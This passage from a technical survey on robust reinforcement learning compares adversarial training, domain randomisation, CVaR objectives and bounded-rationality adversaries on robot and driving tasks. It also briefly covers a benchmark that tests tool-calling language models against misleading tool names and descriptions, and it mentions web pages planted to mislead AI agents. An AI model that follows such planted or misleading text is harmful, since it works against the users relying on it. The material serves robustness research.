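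*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison on simulated robots, with disturbances that changed the robot's true state or its mass and friction. The adversary targeted the return only indirectly, by changing the state in the direction that made the policy's actions larger, because large actions often destabilise a robot. The agents first learned the task without disturbances, which were then introduced more and more often as training went on.

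The results for balancing a pendulum were mixed. When an adversary disturbed the state, the adversarially trained policy did better at the frequencies used in training, but the policy trained on random disturbances did better at higher frequencies. Under random disturbances, only the adversarially trained policy held up at every frequency. Both policies were far more robust than an ordinary one to changes in mass and friction, and Mandlekar and colleagues could not tell whether the adversary had added much. They trained 15 agents of each type and compared only those with the best learning curves, because many of the others did badly. Someone who trained only one agent would see less consistent results.

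Pan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the adversary. Their drivers trained for 550,000 steps without interference, and then either a random agent or a trained adversary took over the controls for one step after every ten. The scores below count only the −2.5 penalty for crashing or getting stuck. All the drivers in the table use an ensemble of value networks, and the risk-averse ones also avoid actions on which the networks disagree.

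| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary, risk-averse | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Even in the random test, drivers trained against the adversary did better than those trained on random actions (−0.5 versus −1.0). This is the opposite of the grid results, where SA-PPO was weaker than LRPG under random noise. Training on random actions hardly helped against the adversary, with or without risk aversion. A driver trained only on random actions has probably never needed to recover from a sustained push towards the wall.

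### One adversary or several

A policy trained against a learning adversary can still fail when the disturbance changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always blows from the north with a force of 1, the robot learns to cancel it by pushing north with a force of 1. If the wind then stops, the robot's own push drives it north. If the wind reverses instead, the robot faces a total force of 2, twice what it would face if it had never learned to compensate.

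A single adversary that adds Gaussian randomness to its actions does not solve this, because a Gaussian has only one peak and cannot represent a choice between two steady winds. If the randomness is small, the robot can still cancel the average wind. If it is large, the wind keeps changing direction and mostly averages out, so the robot never prepares for a strong wind that lasts.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the policy against a population of adversaries, using PPO for all of them. At the start of each run, the program picks one adversary at random. Each adversary minimises the policy's return in its own runs, while the policy maximises its average return over all of them:

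$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\phi_i)$$

Here $\theta$ are the policy's parameters and $\phi_i$ are those of adversary $i$. If the policy learns to cancel one adversary, another can gain by applying a different disturbance. The objective doesn't force the adversaries to differ, but they start from different random networks, and Vinitsky and colleagues found this variety sufficient. They expected diminishing returns from adding adversaries, because each one would have fewer runs to learn from.

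Vinitsky and colleagues tested on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, with adversaries that add a force to the robot's own actions. Training against one adversary did not consistently make policies more robust, and new adversaries could exploit the trained policies. Policies trained against a population of adversaries resisted new ones and also coped better with changes in mass and friction that the adversaries could not imitate. They were about as robust as policies trained with domain randomisation, which had an advantage because the researchers chose every method's settings using the ranges that domain randomisation trained on.

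They also note that the return against the training adversary can be misleading when choosing those settings, because a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low one may mean that the policy is weak. They therefore compared settings on a separate set of tasks with altered mass and friction.

### Disturbances of a different shape

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested these methods on balancing a pole on a cart. The square-root effect is small in this task because there are only four readings, so random noise moves a decision about half as far as the worst error. They trained PPO, SAC, the single-adversary method of Pinto and colleagues and the population method without adding any other disturbance. They then disturbed the observations, the actions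 or the pole itself with five signals: white noise, a lasting step, a two-step impulse, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave.

The robust methods did not consistently outperform PPO. The population method did best when white noise affected the actions. PPO did best under strong white noise in the observations, and under step disturbances that persisted in either the actions or the observations. It also kept almost all of its return when a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons acted on the cart.

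The shape of the signal often mattered more than the training method. All four policies performed well with white noise in their observations, and even a very large brief impulse there hardly affected them. Under a sawtooth or triangle wave in the observations, all four quickly lost nearly all of their return. This fits the car example, since white noise changes sign from step to step and partly cancels, while a slow wave keeps the readings wrong in one direction long enough for the pole to fall. Testing only with independent noise would not reveal this weakness.

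Training on white noise didn't help much either. PPO and the population method almost always did best when trained with little or no noise, even in noisy tests. Training with noise in the observations reduced the return to nearly zero. For noise in the dynamics, Glossop and colleagues doubled PPO's training to 2 million steps, but the policies trained with noise were still worse.

Domain randomisation, by contrast, improved robustness to disturbances absent from training. In a supplementary experiment, Glossop and colleagues randomised the length and mass of the pole and the mass of the cart, then measured the root-mean-square distance from the goal, where smaller is better.

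| Test | PPO | Narrow range | Middle range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Parameters multiplied by 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Parameters multiplied by 8 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| Noise in observations and actions | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.58 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 1.51 |

Training with the widest range cut the error under taps by more than 90%, although no policy had trained with taps or noisy readings. The same method showed no clear advantage on a simulated quadrotor, where it did not learn to follow the path accurately even without disturbances. The adversarial methods generalized less. On both the cart and the quadrotor, each did better than PPO mainly on the kind of disturbance it had trained on, which was an outside force for the single adversary and action noise for the population.

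Ezgi Korkmaz reported in 2023 that Atari policies trained with the leading adversarial methods were less robust than ordinary policies to natural changes in the image, such as blurring, rotation and altered brightness.

### Why the results differ

For a policy that uses a weighted sum, the effects of the worst error and of random noise are both proportional to $\|w\|$. Training that makes the weights smaller therefore protects against both, but random noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long to shrink the weights as much. This may explain why Kos and Song's agent could learn to resist attacks by training on random noise. Their noise raised each pixel by up to 0.05 or 0.1, while their weakest attack changed it by 0.001. At 0.05, the noise was about 29 times as long as that attack, not far from $\sqrt d=\sqrt{1764}=42$. The shared dependence on $\|w\|$ can also explain why LRPG and SA-PPO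 each helped on the other's test, since both penalise changes in action.

But training against a disturbance that always takes the same form can shift the policy's weights from one input to another instead of shrinking them. Suppose that two sensors measure the same position and the policy uses their average. If training disturbs only the left sensor, the policy learns to ignore it and rely on the right one. An error of 1 in the right sensor then shifts the policy's estimate by 1 instead of 0.5. The walker that leans against a north wind has the same problem, and something similar may have happened to Korkmaz's policies, although nobody has shown this. The attack budget explains only part of Korkmaz's result. Atari defences usually train against changes of about one brightness level per pixel, and rotating an image changes it by far more, so stability within the budget guarantees nothing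 for rotated images. That would explain why the policies did no better than ordinary ones, but not why they did worse.

Domain randomisation on the cart probably worked because no fixed response suits both a long pole and a short one. The policy therefore has to correct whatever motion it observes, and the same correction works after a tap.

The timing of the disturbance also matters. Kos and Song, Mandlekar and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all let the agent learn the clean task before they disturbed it. In LRPG, the agent never acts on noisy observations during training. In the grid tasks, Jarne Ornia and colleagues also left out the penalty for the first third of training, because otherwise many agents settled on a constant policy before ever reaching the goal. Glossop and colleagues added noise throughout training, and their agents may never have learned to balance the pole well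 enough for robustness to matter.

Finally, the agents reported in these studies are not comparable, because Mandlekar and colleagues selected the best of 15 and Jarne Ornia and colleagues selected the median of ten. If training is as unreliable as Mandlekar and colleagues describe, how the agent is selected could change which method looks better.

### Faults that a language model never met in training

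*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer in language models that call software tools, such as a search function or a database. It treats such a model as an agent in a POMDP and sorts the faults the agent faces into four groups. Observation faults are typing errors and rewordings. Action faults add confusing duplicate tools. Metadata faults give a tool a misleading name or a misleading description of its cost and speed. Runtime faults are errors returned when the model calls a tool, such as a timeout or a refused login.

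They trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples containing faults from the first three groups. The training had no runtime faults, because its examples were fixed texts in which no tool ran. The table compares this model with the original and with one trained the same way on clean examples. The last four columns show the percentage points of accuracy each model lost under each group of faults.

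| Model | Clean accuracy | Observation | Action | Metadata | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained on randomised faults | 64.3% | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training on randomised faults reduced the loss from runtime faults by 8.4 points compared with clean training, although the training data contained no runtime faults. It did not improve performance on duplicate tools, which were in the training data. A version trained with about half of its examples clean did equally well on runtime faults, with a loss of 23.2 points.

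Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model learning to keep trying. After clean training, the model failed 808 of the runtime tests. It gave up without calling a tool again in 380 of these failures (47%) and made a wrong call in the other 428. After training on randomised faults, it failed 702 tests. Cases of giving up fell to about 240 (34% of failures), while wrong calls rose to about 462. These counts fit the explanation, but they do not show which part of the training made the model more persistent.

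Some of the improvement also reflects damage done by training on clean examples. Runtime faults lowered the model's accuracy by 23.7 points before reinforcement learning and by 31.5 points after clean training. With randomised training, the loss was about the same as before reinforcement learning, and clean accuracy was higher. Accuracy under runtime faults was 37.1% for the original model, 32.3% after clean training and 41.2% after randomised training, so the gain over the original model was about half the gain over clean training.

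A separate test provides evidence that training on some faults does improve robustness to others. Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on observation and action faults, and its accuracy under metadata faults was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training. When a training set of the same size included metadata faults, accuracy was 30.3%, so training on the actual fault was still much more effective.

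The experiment used one small model and 199 test questions, each with a single request from the user. The reported uncertainty covers the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs. The runtime test also favours persistence, because it always makes the first call fail and gives full marks for a correct call on the next turn, even after a refused login. If a real login had expired, the second call would fail too.

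## Objectives between the average and the worst case

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopper to maximize its average return across simulators that differed in mass, friction, damping and joint inertia. In tests across such simulators, its average return was 3,224, but a tenth of its returns were 1,354 or lower.

Training for the worst case guards against unexpected disturbances. But if the designer allows very strong ones, the policy with the best worst-case performance may be one that doesn't attempt the task.

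### The bridge

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues show this with a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 1 for reaching the top-left corner. Some cells end the run with a reward of −1, and the path to the goal is a narrow bridge between them. Within a limit, an adversary can change where each move takes the agent. Robust value iteration, the standard way to compute the best worst-case policy in a small problem, gives a policy that avoids this path.

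To see why, consider a simplified version in which the bridge takes five steps, the agent cannot turn back, and the adversary may push it off with probability up to 0.15 at each step. Ignoring discounting, crossing is worth $2\times0.85^5-1\approx-0.11$. Staying away is worth 0, so the agent stays away, and more training will not change that. The designer could weaken the adversary everywhere, but then it would be too weak on open ground, where the agent can recover from much larger disturbances.

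Schott, Gherbi and colleagues instead vary the strength of the attack from state to state. Let $Q^*_{\text{clean}}(x,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then acting optimally with no disturbance, and let $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(x,a)$ be the same quantity under the most damaging attack within the budget. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still earn

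$$Q^*_{\xi}(x,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(x,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*_{\text{clean}}(x,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(x,a)\big)$$

for every state and action. At $\alpha=0$ only the budget limits the adversary, and at $\alpha=1$ it cannot lower any return.

With $\alpha=0.3$, crossing the bridge must be worth at least $-0.11+0.3\times1.11\approx0.22$. If the adversary pushes with the same probability at every step, that probability can be at most 0.094, and the agent does better by crossing. The agent also reaches the goal in the original grid at $\alpha=0.3$.

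If the adversary lowers every value to the permitted minimum, the agent gives up clean return only when doing so raises the worst-case return by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean loss. Staying off the bridge raises the worst-case return by 0.11 and lowers the clean return by 1, so the agent crosses whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.1.

The attack budget still matters. If it is so large that the adversary can reduce every return to the same value, the permitted minimum ranks actions exactly as the clean problem does. Training may then teach the agent to recover from disturbances, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a detour around the bridge.

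### Choosing the strength at each state

Nobody can compute these optimal values for a large problem. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues estimate them from a reference policy, which is a copy of the current policy that follows it with a delay. Their version for false observations takes four steps each time the agent acts:

1. A gradient gives the direction of the attack, which is the change in the observation that most lowers the estimated value of the resulting action.
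2. One network estimates the reference policy's return when all attacks have the same size. The program takes its estimates for no attack and for attacks of the full budget, and averages them with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.
3. A second network estimates the return if the next attack has size $m$ and later attacks are reward-preserving. The program tries 40 sizes, starting at the budget and shrinking by a quarter each time, and picks the largest whose estimated return reaches the average from step 2.
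4. The program draws the actual size from an exponential distribution that puts 99% of its probability below the size from step 3.

For example, if the estimated return is 100 without attacks and 20 under full attack, and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack may not lower it below 68. Because of the random draw, the average attack is only about a fifth of the permitted size, so training is milder than $\alpha$ suggests.

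Using a reference policy also changes which return $\alpha$ protects. In the left-or-right problem, the best policy earns 1 without an adversary and, by waiting, 0.6 against free flips. At $\alpha=0.6$, the definition requires that an adapted agent can still earn 0.84, so an adversary that flips at random may flip at most 8% of the time, and the agent should follow its observation. But a reference policy that always follows the observation earns 1 without attacks and −1 under free flips. At the same $\alpha$, this policy must still earn only 0.2, so the adversary may flip 40% of the time, and against that adversary the agent should wait.

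Schott, Gherbi and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy with SAC for 20 million steps, then for another 30 million under attack, with three training runs per setting. They tested the policies under attacks of length 0 to 0.2. Policies trained at one fixed strength did much worse under considerably weaker or stronger attacks. Policies trained with strengths drawn uniformly at random covered a wider range. In the main comparison, training with $\alpha=0.6$ beat both at every strength, including with no attack. Any $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 gave good results across the range. With two other kinds of attack, policies trained at a particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

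The evidence comes from one task, and the main test used the same kind of attack as training. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and the budget by searching over similar tests. They did not test the policies against the learned adversaries that did the most damage in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, so worst-case returns may be much lower than these results suggest.

### The worst tenth of the runs

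Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the bad outcomes. For a return $G$ and a fraction $f$, it is the mean of the worst fraction $f$ of returns:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_f(G)=\max_{y}\Big\{y-\frac1f\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,y-G)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $y$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $f$ of runs from the rest. If a policy earns 1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the others, its average is 0.8, and its CVaR is 0 at $f=0.2$ and −1 at $f=0.1$. CVaR equals the average at $f=1$ and approaches the worst case as $f$ approaches 0.

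EPOpt applies this to domain randomisation. In each round, the program draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction $f$ of the runs. For the first 100 of 200 rounds it uses all of them, because a policy-gradient method needs good runs in order to learn what to do more often. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the hopper over a grid of physical parameters:

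| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| All runs ($f=1$) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| $f=0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| $f=0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| $f=0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| $f=0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Training on the worst tenth ($f = 0.1$) lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. The best value of $f$ isn't obvious in advance. Halving it to 0.05 hardly helped the 5th percentile and lowered everything else, while at 0.5 the worst returns were lower than with ordinary averaging.

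Rajeswaran and colleagues define their objective over simulators, but their algorithm ranks single runs, so it also penalises unlucky runs in simulators where the policy does well on average. If the sensor's error rate in the left-or-right problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, following the observation earns an average of 0.43 in the worst tenth of simulators. But 15% of all runs end on the wrong side, so the worst tenth of runs all earn −1.

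*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on learned simulators, describes CVaR in a second way, as the lowest average return an adversary can cause by reweighting whole runs. The adversary can make any run at most $1/f$ times as probable as before, so choosing $f=0.1$ protects against bad runs being up to ten times as common as they are in the simulators. A failure that the simulators never produce still has a probability of zero, whatever $f$ is.

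A related problem is that random sampling may miss very rare failures. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) compared CVaR with an active search for hard cases in computer vision, using programs that generate images from 13 to 69 adjustable parameters. Training on the cases that the search found cut the worst error by a factor of 2.11 compared with random sampling, and by a factor of 1.75 compared with the best of the other robust methods, which included CVaR. They designed the programs so that every image had a recognisable answer, because a worst case means little if it is unsolvable.

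### Keeping the good runs

At $f=0.1$, EPOpt discards 216 of its 240 runs in each round. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) discusses the resulting "blindness to success", in which the agent learns slowly because it never uses its best runs. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but caps returns at a threshold, so that all runs above the threshold count equally.

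A different remedy is to maximise the average return while requiring the CVaR to stay above a minimum. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, base this on a bound for changed dynamics. If each row of transition probabilities moves by a total variation distance of at most $d$, the policy's return changes by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d\,\Big(\max_x V(x)-\min_x V(x)\Big)$$

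where $V(x)$ is the policy's return from state $x$. A similar bound holds for false observations. A policy is therefore safer if no state is much worse than the others. Ying and colleagues replace the lowest $V(x)$ with a CVaR, which is less pessimistic and easier to estimate. This weakens the guarantee, because a disturbance can take a robot into a state that it never reached in training, where its return may be far below the CVaR.

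Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use the same kind of constraint for a four-legged robot. They argue that any risk level chosen beforehand is likely to be wrong because nobody knows what conditions the robot will meet, so they train policies at several levels and let the robot choose between them as it walks. After each trial, the program updates its estimate of each policy's average return, then tries the policy with the highest plausible average. On a real robot, the program settled on the best policy for unfamiliar ground within two minutes. In eight simulated conditions absent from training, the risk-averse policies had nearly twice PPO's return, both on average and in the worst runs. The selection method assumes that conditions stay the same from trial to trial and that the robot can tolerate a few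 bad trials.

More caution does not always help. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) tested a controller that plans by sampling actions in several randomised simulators, on a block-pushing task. Suppose one plan has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three simulators, and another has a cost of 4 in each. A cautious planner prefers the second plan, while an optimistic planner prefers the first because its cost is very low in one simulator. Over 20 simulations, the optimistic planner had the lowest cost. The paper suggests that optimism widens the region around each good plan, which makes good plans easier to find by sampling. The test involved planning rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that an objective can also affect performance by changing how hard the search is.

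### Making disturbances expensive

The designer can also make the adversary pay for the size of its disturbances. In the method of Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, a controller balances a pole on a cart while an adversary pushes the pole with force $w_t$. The cost $c_t$ grows with the pole's angle from the vertical. The controller minimises the following ratio and the adversary maximises it:

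$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t w_t^2\big]}$$

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so the adversary benefits only if the cost more than quadruples. The denominator affects the controller only through the adversary, since for a given adversary the controller is still updated to reduce the cost. The ratio resembles one from $H_\infty$ control, a branch of control theory that limits how much any disturbance can be amplified. Here the ratio is calculated for one learned adversary, so it gives no guarantee against others.

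As written, the ratio favours tiny pushes. Suppose the cost is 2 with no push, 2.06 when the squared pushes add up to 0.01, and 8 when they add up to 1. The ratios are 206 for the tiny push and 8 for the larger one, so the adversary should hardly push at all. The program avoids this by adding 1 to each denominator when it scales the gradients, which has the same effect as adding 1 to both parts of the ratio. The ratios become 3.03 and 4.5, so the larger push now has the higher ratio. The added 1 acts as a trade-off parameter because its effect depends on the units of cost and force, although Lee and Lee add it for numerical stability and say that their method needs no such parameter.

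The experiments compared the method with several others, including domain randomisation over masses, using 20 training runs for each. In the tests, either a constant force acted on the pole or the masses changed. The table gives costs for a single pole, so lower is better.

| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
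| Unrestrained adversary | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomisation did best when the masses changed, as they had in training, and worst under an applied force, which its training had not included. The ratio method ranked between the best and worst methods on both tests.

On a harder task with two linked poles, where a fall ends the run, the ratio method was clearly better. With no force, its cost was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the cost for domain randomisation. At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of its runs, compared with at least 54% for domain randomisation and the other main baselines. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, the ratio method still had the fewest falls, but the poles fell in 78% of its runs. It also had the lowest cost for 8 of 9 combinations of masses,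 although it had never trained on changed masses. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would cause falls that the controller cannot recover from.

### An opponent that starts out random

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, let the adversary push hard from the start but limit how well it aims. Their method, Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), rewards the adversary for acting randomly, with a weight $\tau$ known as the temperature. The adversary then chooses push $w$ in state $x$ with probability

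$$\nu(w\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-Q(x,w)/\tau\big)$$

where $Q(x,w)$ is the robot's return after that push. If one push leaves the robot with a return of 0 and another leaves it with 1, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time at $\tau=10$, 73% at $\tau=1$ and almost always at $\tau=0.1$. Game theorists call this bounded rationality.

Training starts at a high temperature, so the robot first learns to cope with random pushes. The program draws temperatures from a distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero in small steps, as long as the robot's expected return stays above a chosen minimum. If the return drops below the minimum, the temperature stays where it is or rises.

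Reddi and colleagues measured return on 15 simulated tasks, first against a new adversary trained to beat the finished policy, and then with changed physical properties such as mass and friction. The table gives average changes relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

| Training | New adversary | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary at full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
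| Force limit raised as the robot improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Only QARL did better than ordinary SAC against new adversaries. The method that raised the force limit as the robot improved did much worse, although it used the same kind of schedule. This may be because QARL's robot meets strong pushes throughout training, while the other robot meets only weak ones at first.

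A more recent method discourages the adversary from attacking when the robot is close to falling. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary kept a simulated walker near the ground, where it learned little about running. They lower the adversary's reward when the robot is in a risky state, such as having its torso below a set height. Over five training runs, this gave higher and steadier returns than an adversary that ignored risk. Attacking harder in risky states gave lower returns. The designer has to list the ways the robot can fail and set a threshold for each.

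### The settings that remain

| Method | Main setting | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-preserving attacks | Share $\alpha$ of the return gap to preserve | Attack budget |
| CVaR | Fraction $f$ of bad runs | Distribution over simulators |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | The added constant, usually left at 1 | Limit on force |
| QARL | Minimum return during training | Limit on force |

All of these methods still need a noise distribution or a budget, but some make a poor choice less harmful. A designer who doubts the simulators' probabilities can choose $f$ by estimating how many times too low the probability of a bad run might be. Data from the real machine can help with this estimate, so $f$ is easier to justify than a claim that the distribution is exactly right.

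QARL's minimum return is even easier to explain, because an owner usually knows what counts as failure. Like LRPG's tolerance, it is in units of return, but it applies to the return under attack. If the robot cannot stay above the minimum as the adversary improves, training ends with an adversary that still acts partly at random. The designer should therefore check the adversary's final temperature before describing the policy as trained for the worst case.

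The share $\alpha$ is harder to justify. It sets how much clean return to trade for worst-case return, and that trade makes sense only if the attack budget is realistic. An owner who could justify a realistic budget would have less need of $\alpha$. The constant in the ratio is the hardest to justify, because its effect changes with the units used to measure force.

Reward-preserving attacks and the method of Wu and colleagues also perturb the agent less where it is most fragile. That is reasonable for wind, which is no more likely to gust when the robot is on the bridge than at any other time. It is less reasonable for an opponent, who would wait until the robot was on the bridge before attacking.

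## Deciding whether there is an adversary

Wind can push a robot as hard as an opponent can, but only the opponent can time the push to do the most harm. Whether to train for the average or the worst case therefore depends partly on whether someone will be choosing the disturbance.

### Aim, knowledge and adaptation

An adversary aims to lower the return, knows something about the policy or the state, and adapts when the policy changes. The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' model has all three properties in a strong form, since it knows both the true state and the exact policy. Real sources of disturbance often have only some of these properties.

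| Source of disturbance | Aims to lower the return | Knows the policy or state | Adapts to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | No | No, though its errors may depend on the state | No |
| Wind | No | No | No |
| Satellite signal reflected by buildings | No | No, though its errors depend on position | No |
| Jammed satellite signal | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Spoofed satellite signal | Usually | Often the vehicle's position | Often |
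| Rival player | Yes | The state, and perhaps past games | Yes |
| Web page planted for AI agents | As a side effect | How such agents usually behave | Through its author |

A practical test is whether the disturbance would change if the designer replaced the policy. Wind would not change. But the test can give false positives. For example, a policy that drives its motors hard may overheat a nearby sensor, so a gentler policy would get better readings. The sensor still isn't an adversary, because its errors don't adapt to exploit a new weakness in the gentler policy.

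Satellite navigation problems are hard to classify as adversarial or not because very different causes produce the same symptom. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) lists the problems that small drones face in cities: reflections from buildings can shift a position by tens of metres, tall buildings block the signal, and people jam it or spoof it (send false signals that the receiver accepts as real). Even jamming may not be aimed at the drone, since a driver who jams the tracker in a company van also disrupts nearby receivers.

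Someone who plants a malicious web page usually wants money, and lowers the user's return only as a side effect. Assuming the worst case then overestimates the harm, because the attacker has no reason to do damage that doesn't make money. The published page stays the same until the attacker rewrites it, which they can do when it stops working. By contrast, the misleading tool names in AgentRobustBench are faults that nobody tuned to a particular model, although an attacker could write the same text.

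### Is worst-case training wasted without an adversary?

A designer of warehouse robots might argue as follows:

1. Nobody in the warehouse is trying to make the robots fail.
2. The disturbances therefore come from a distribution that does not depend on the policy.
3. Under that distribution, the worst disturbance within the attack budget almost never happens.
4. Preparing for it lowers the return in ordinary conditions.
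5. Preparing for it has no other benefit.

If all this is true, the lost return brings no benefit. A warehouse may well have no attacker, and the noise is then usually independent of the policy, except in cases like the overheated sensor. Preparing for the worst case often lowers the ordinary return, but SA-PPO's humanoid did better than plain PPO even without an attack.

The claim that the worst disturbance almost never happens is much weaker, because it usually relies on errors being independent. Suppose a car's sensor makes 25 errors in a run, each equally likely to push the car left or right. If the errors are independent, all 25 push it toward the wall about once in 34 million runs. If the sensor keeps the same error throughout a run, this happens in half of all runs. A worst-case model that lets every error point the same way describes that sensor better than independent noise does.

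A designer who knows that errors persist can add persistent random errors to the simulator. Assuming the worst case is more useful when the designer knows roughly how large the errors are but not what pattern they follow. Zongo and Wei, for example, let an adversary shift each drone's reported position by up to 60 m along each axis and its speed by up to 2 m/s, and argue that this also covers milder errors. During flight, a program computes the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the readings and gives it to a policy trained with PPO on accurate data. In simulation, this cut the number of times two drones came within 100 m of each other by 90%. The errors in these tests were also adversarial, so the result does not show how much the method would help with ordinary reflections.

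Worst-case methods can also help when no adversary will ever appear, because an adversary is good at finding failures. If a policy fails in one run in a million, 10,000 random test runs have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. A search directed toward low returns may find it quickly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for failures in policies that interact with other agents. It needs neither gradients nor a trained attacker. Such a search shows that a failure exists, but the designer still has to estimate how often it would occur in use.

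The defender of the original argument can reply that a wrong budget also does harm. In Zongo and Wei's method, the program moves each drone's reported position toward the other by the assumed error. At the full 60 m, two drones that appear 200 m apart along one axis look only 80 m apart to the policy. If the readings were accurate, the policy would react to a conflict that did not exist. A budget can also be too small. In the left-or-right problem, a designer who assumes a budget just below 2 will follow the sensor, and an attacker who can manage 2 then reduces the return to −1.

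In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) also complain that planning for a set of possible transition probabilities makes the policy too cautious if the set is too large. In the journal version, they call the choice of this set crucial and say the literature had largely left it unaddressed.

This objection is weaker against testing than against training. A tester can ignore a failure that could not happen in practice, but a policy trained to resist impossible disturbances has a lower return as a result.

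### How likely an adversary has to be

A designer who is unsure can put a probability on the adversary. In the left-or-right problem, let the sensor's ordinary error rate be 0.05, and let $q$ now be the probability that an adversary is present and flips every reading. Following the observation earns 0.9 without the adversary and −1 with it, so on average it earns

$$0.9(1-q)-q=0.9-1.9q$$

Waiting always earns 0.6, which is better than following the sensor once $q$ exceeds $0.3/1.9$, or about 0.16. Waiting can be the better choice even when an adversary is unlikely, because following earns only 0.3 more than waiting if the sensor is honest and 1.6 less if it is not.

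The break-even probability falls quickly as attacks become more harmful. If the agent loses 100 when an attacker misleads it, but still loses 1 when it makes an accidental error, waiting is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.003.

Past experience gives some evidence about $q$. If each use has the same independent chance of an attack, 18 uses without an attack are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 0.16. It takes about 1,000 such uses to conclude that $q$ is below 0.003.

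But the chance of an attack may depend on the policy. An agent that always waits gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so a long record without attacks is weak evidence about whether it would be attacked if it began to follow its sensor. Suppose the attacker loses 0.5 by attacking and gains 1 whenever the agent goes to the wrong side. If the agent follows its sensor with probability $\phi$ and otherwise waits, an attack raises the probability of a wrong move from $0.05\phi$ to $\phi$. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if $0.95\phi>0.5$, which requires $\phi$ to be above about 0.53.

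An agent that follows 52% of the time therefore earns about 0.76, compared with 0.6 for always waiting and −1 for always following, which draws the attack. If $q$ is fixed, no mixture of waiting and following can earn more than the better of the two. The result assumes that the attacker knows $\phi$ and that the designer knows what an attack costs, and neither is certain in practice.

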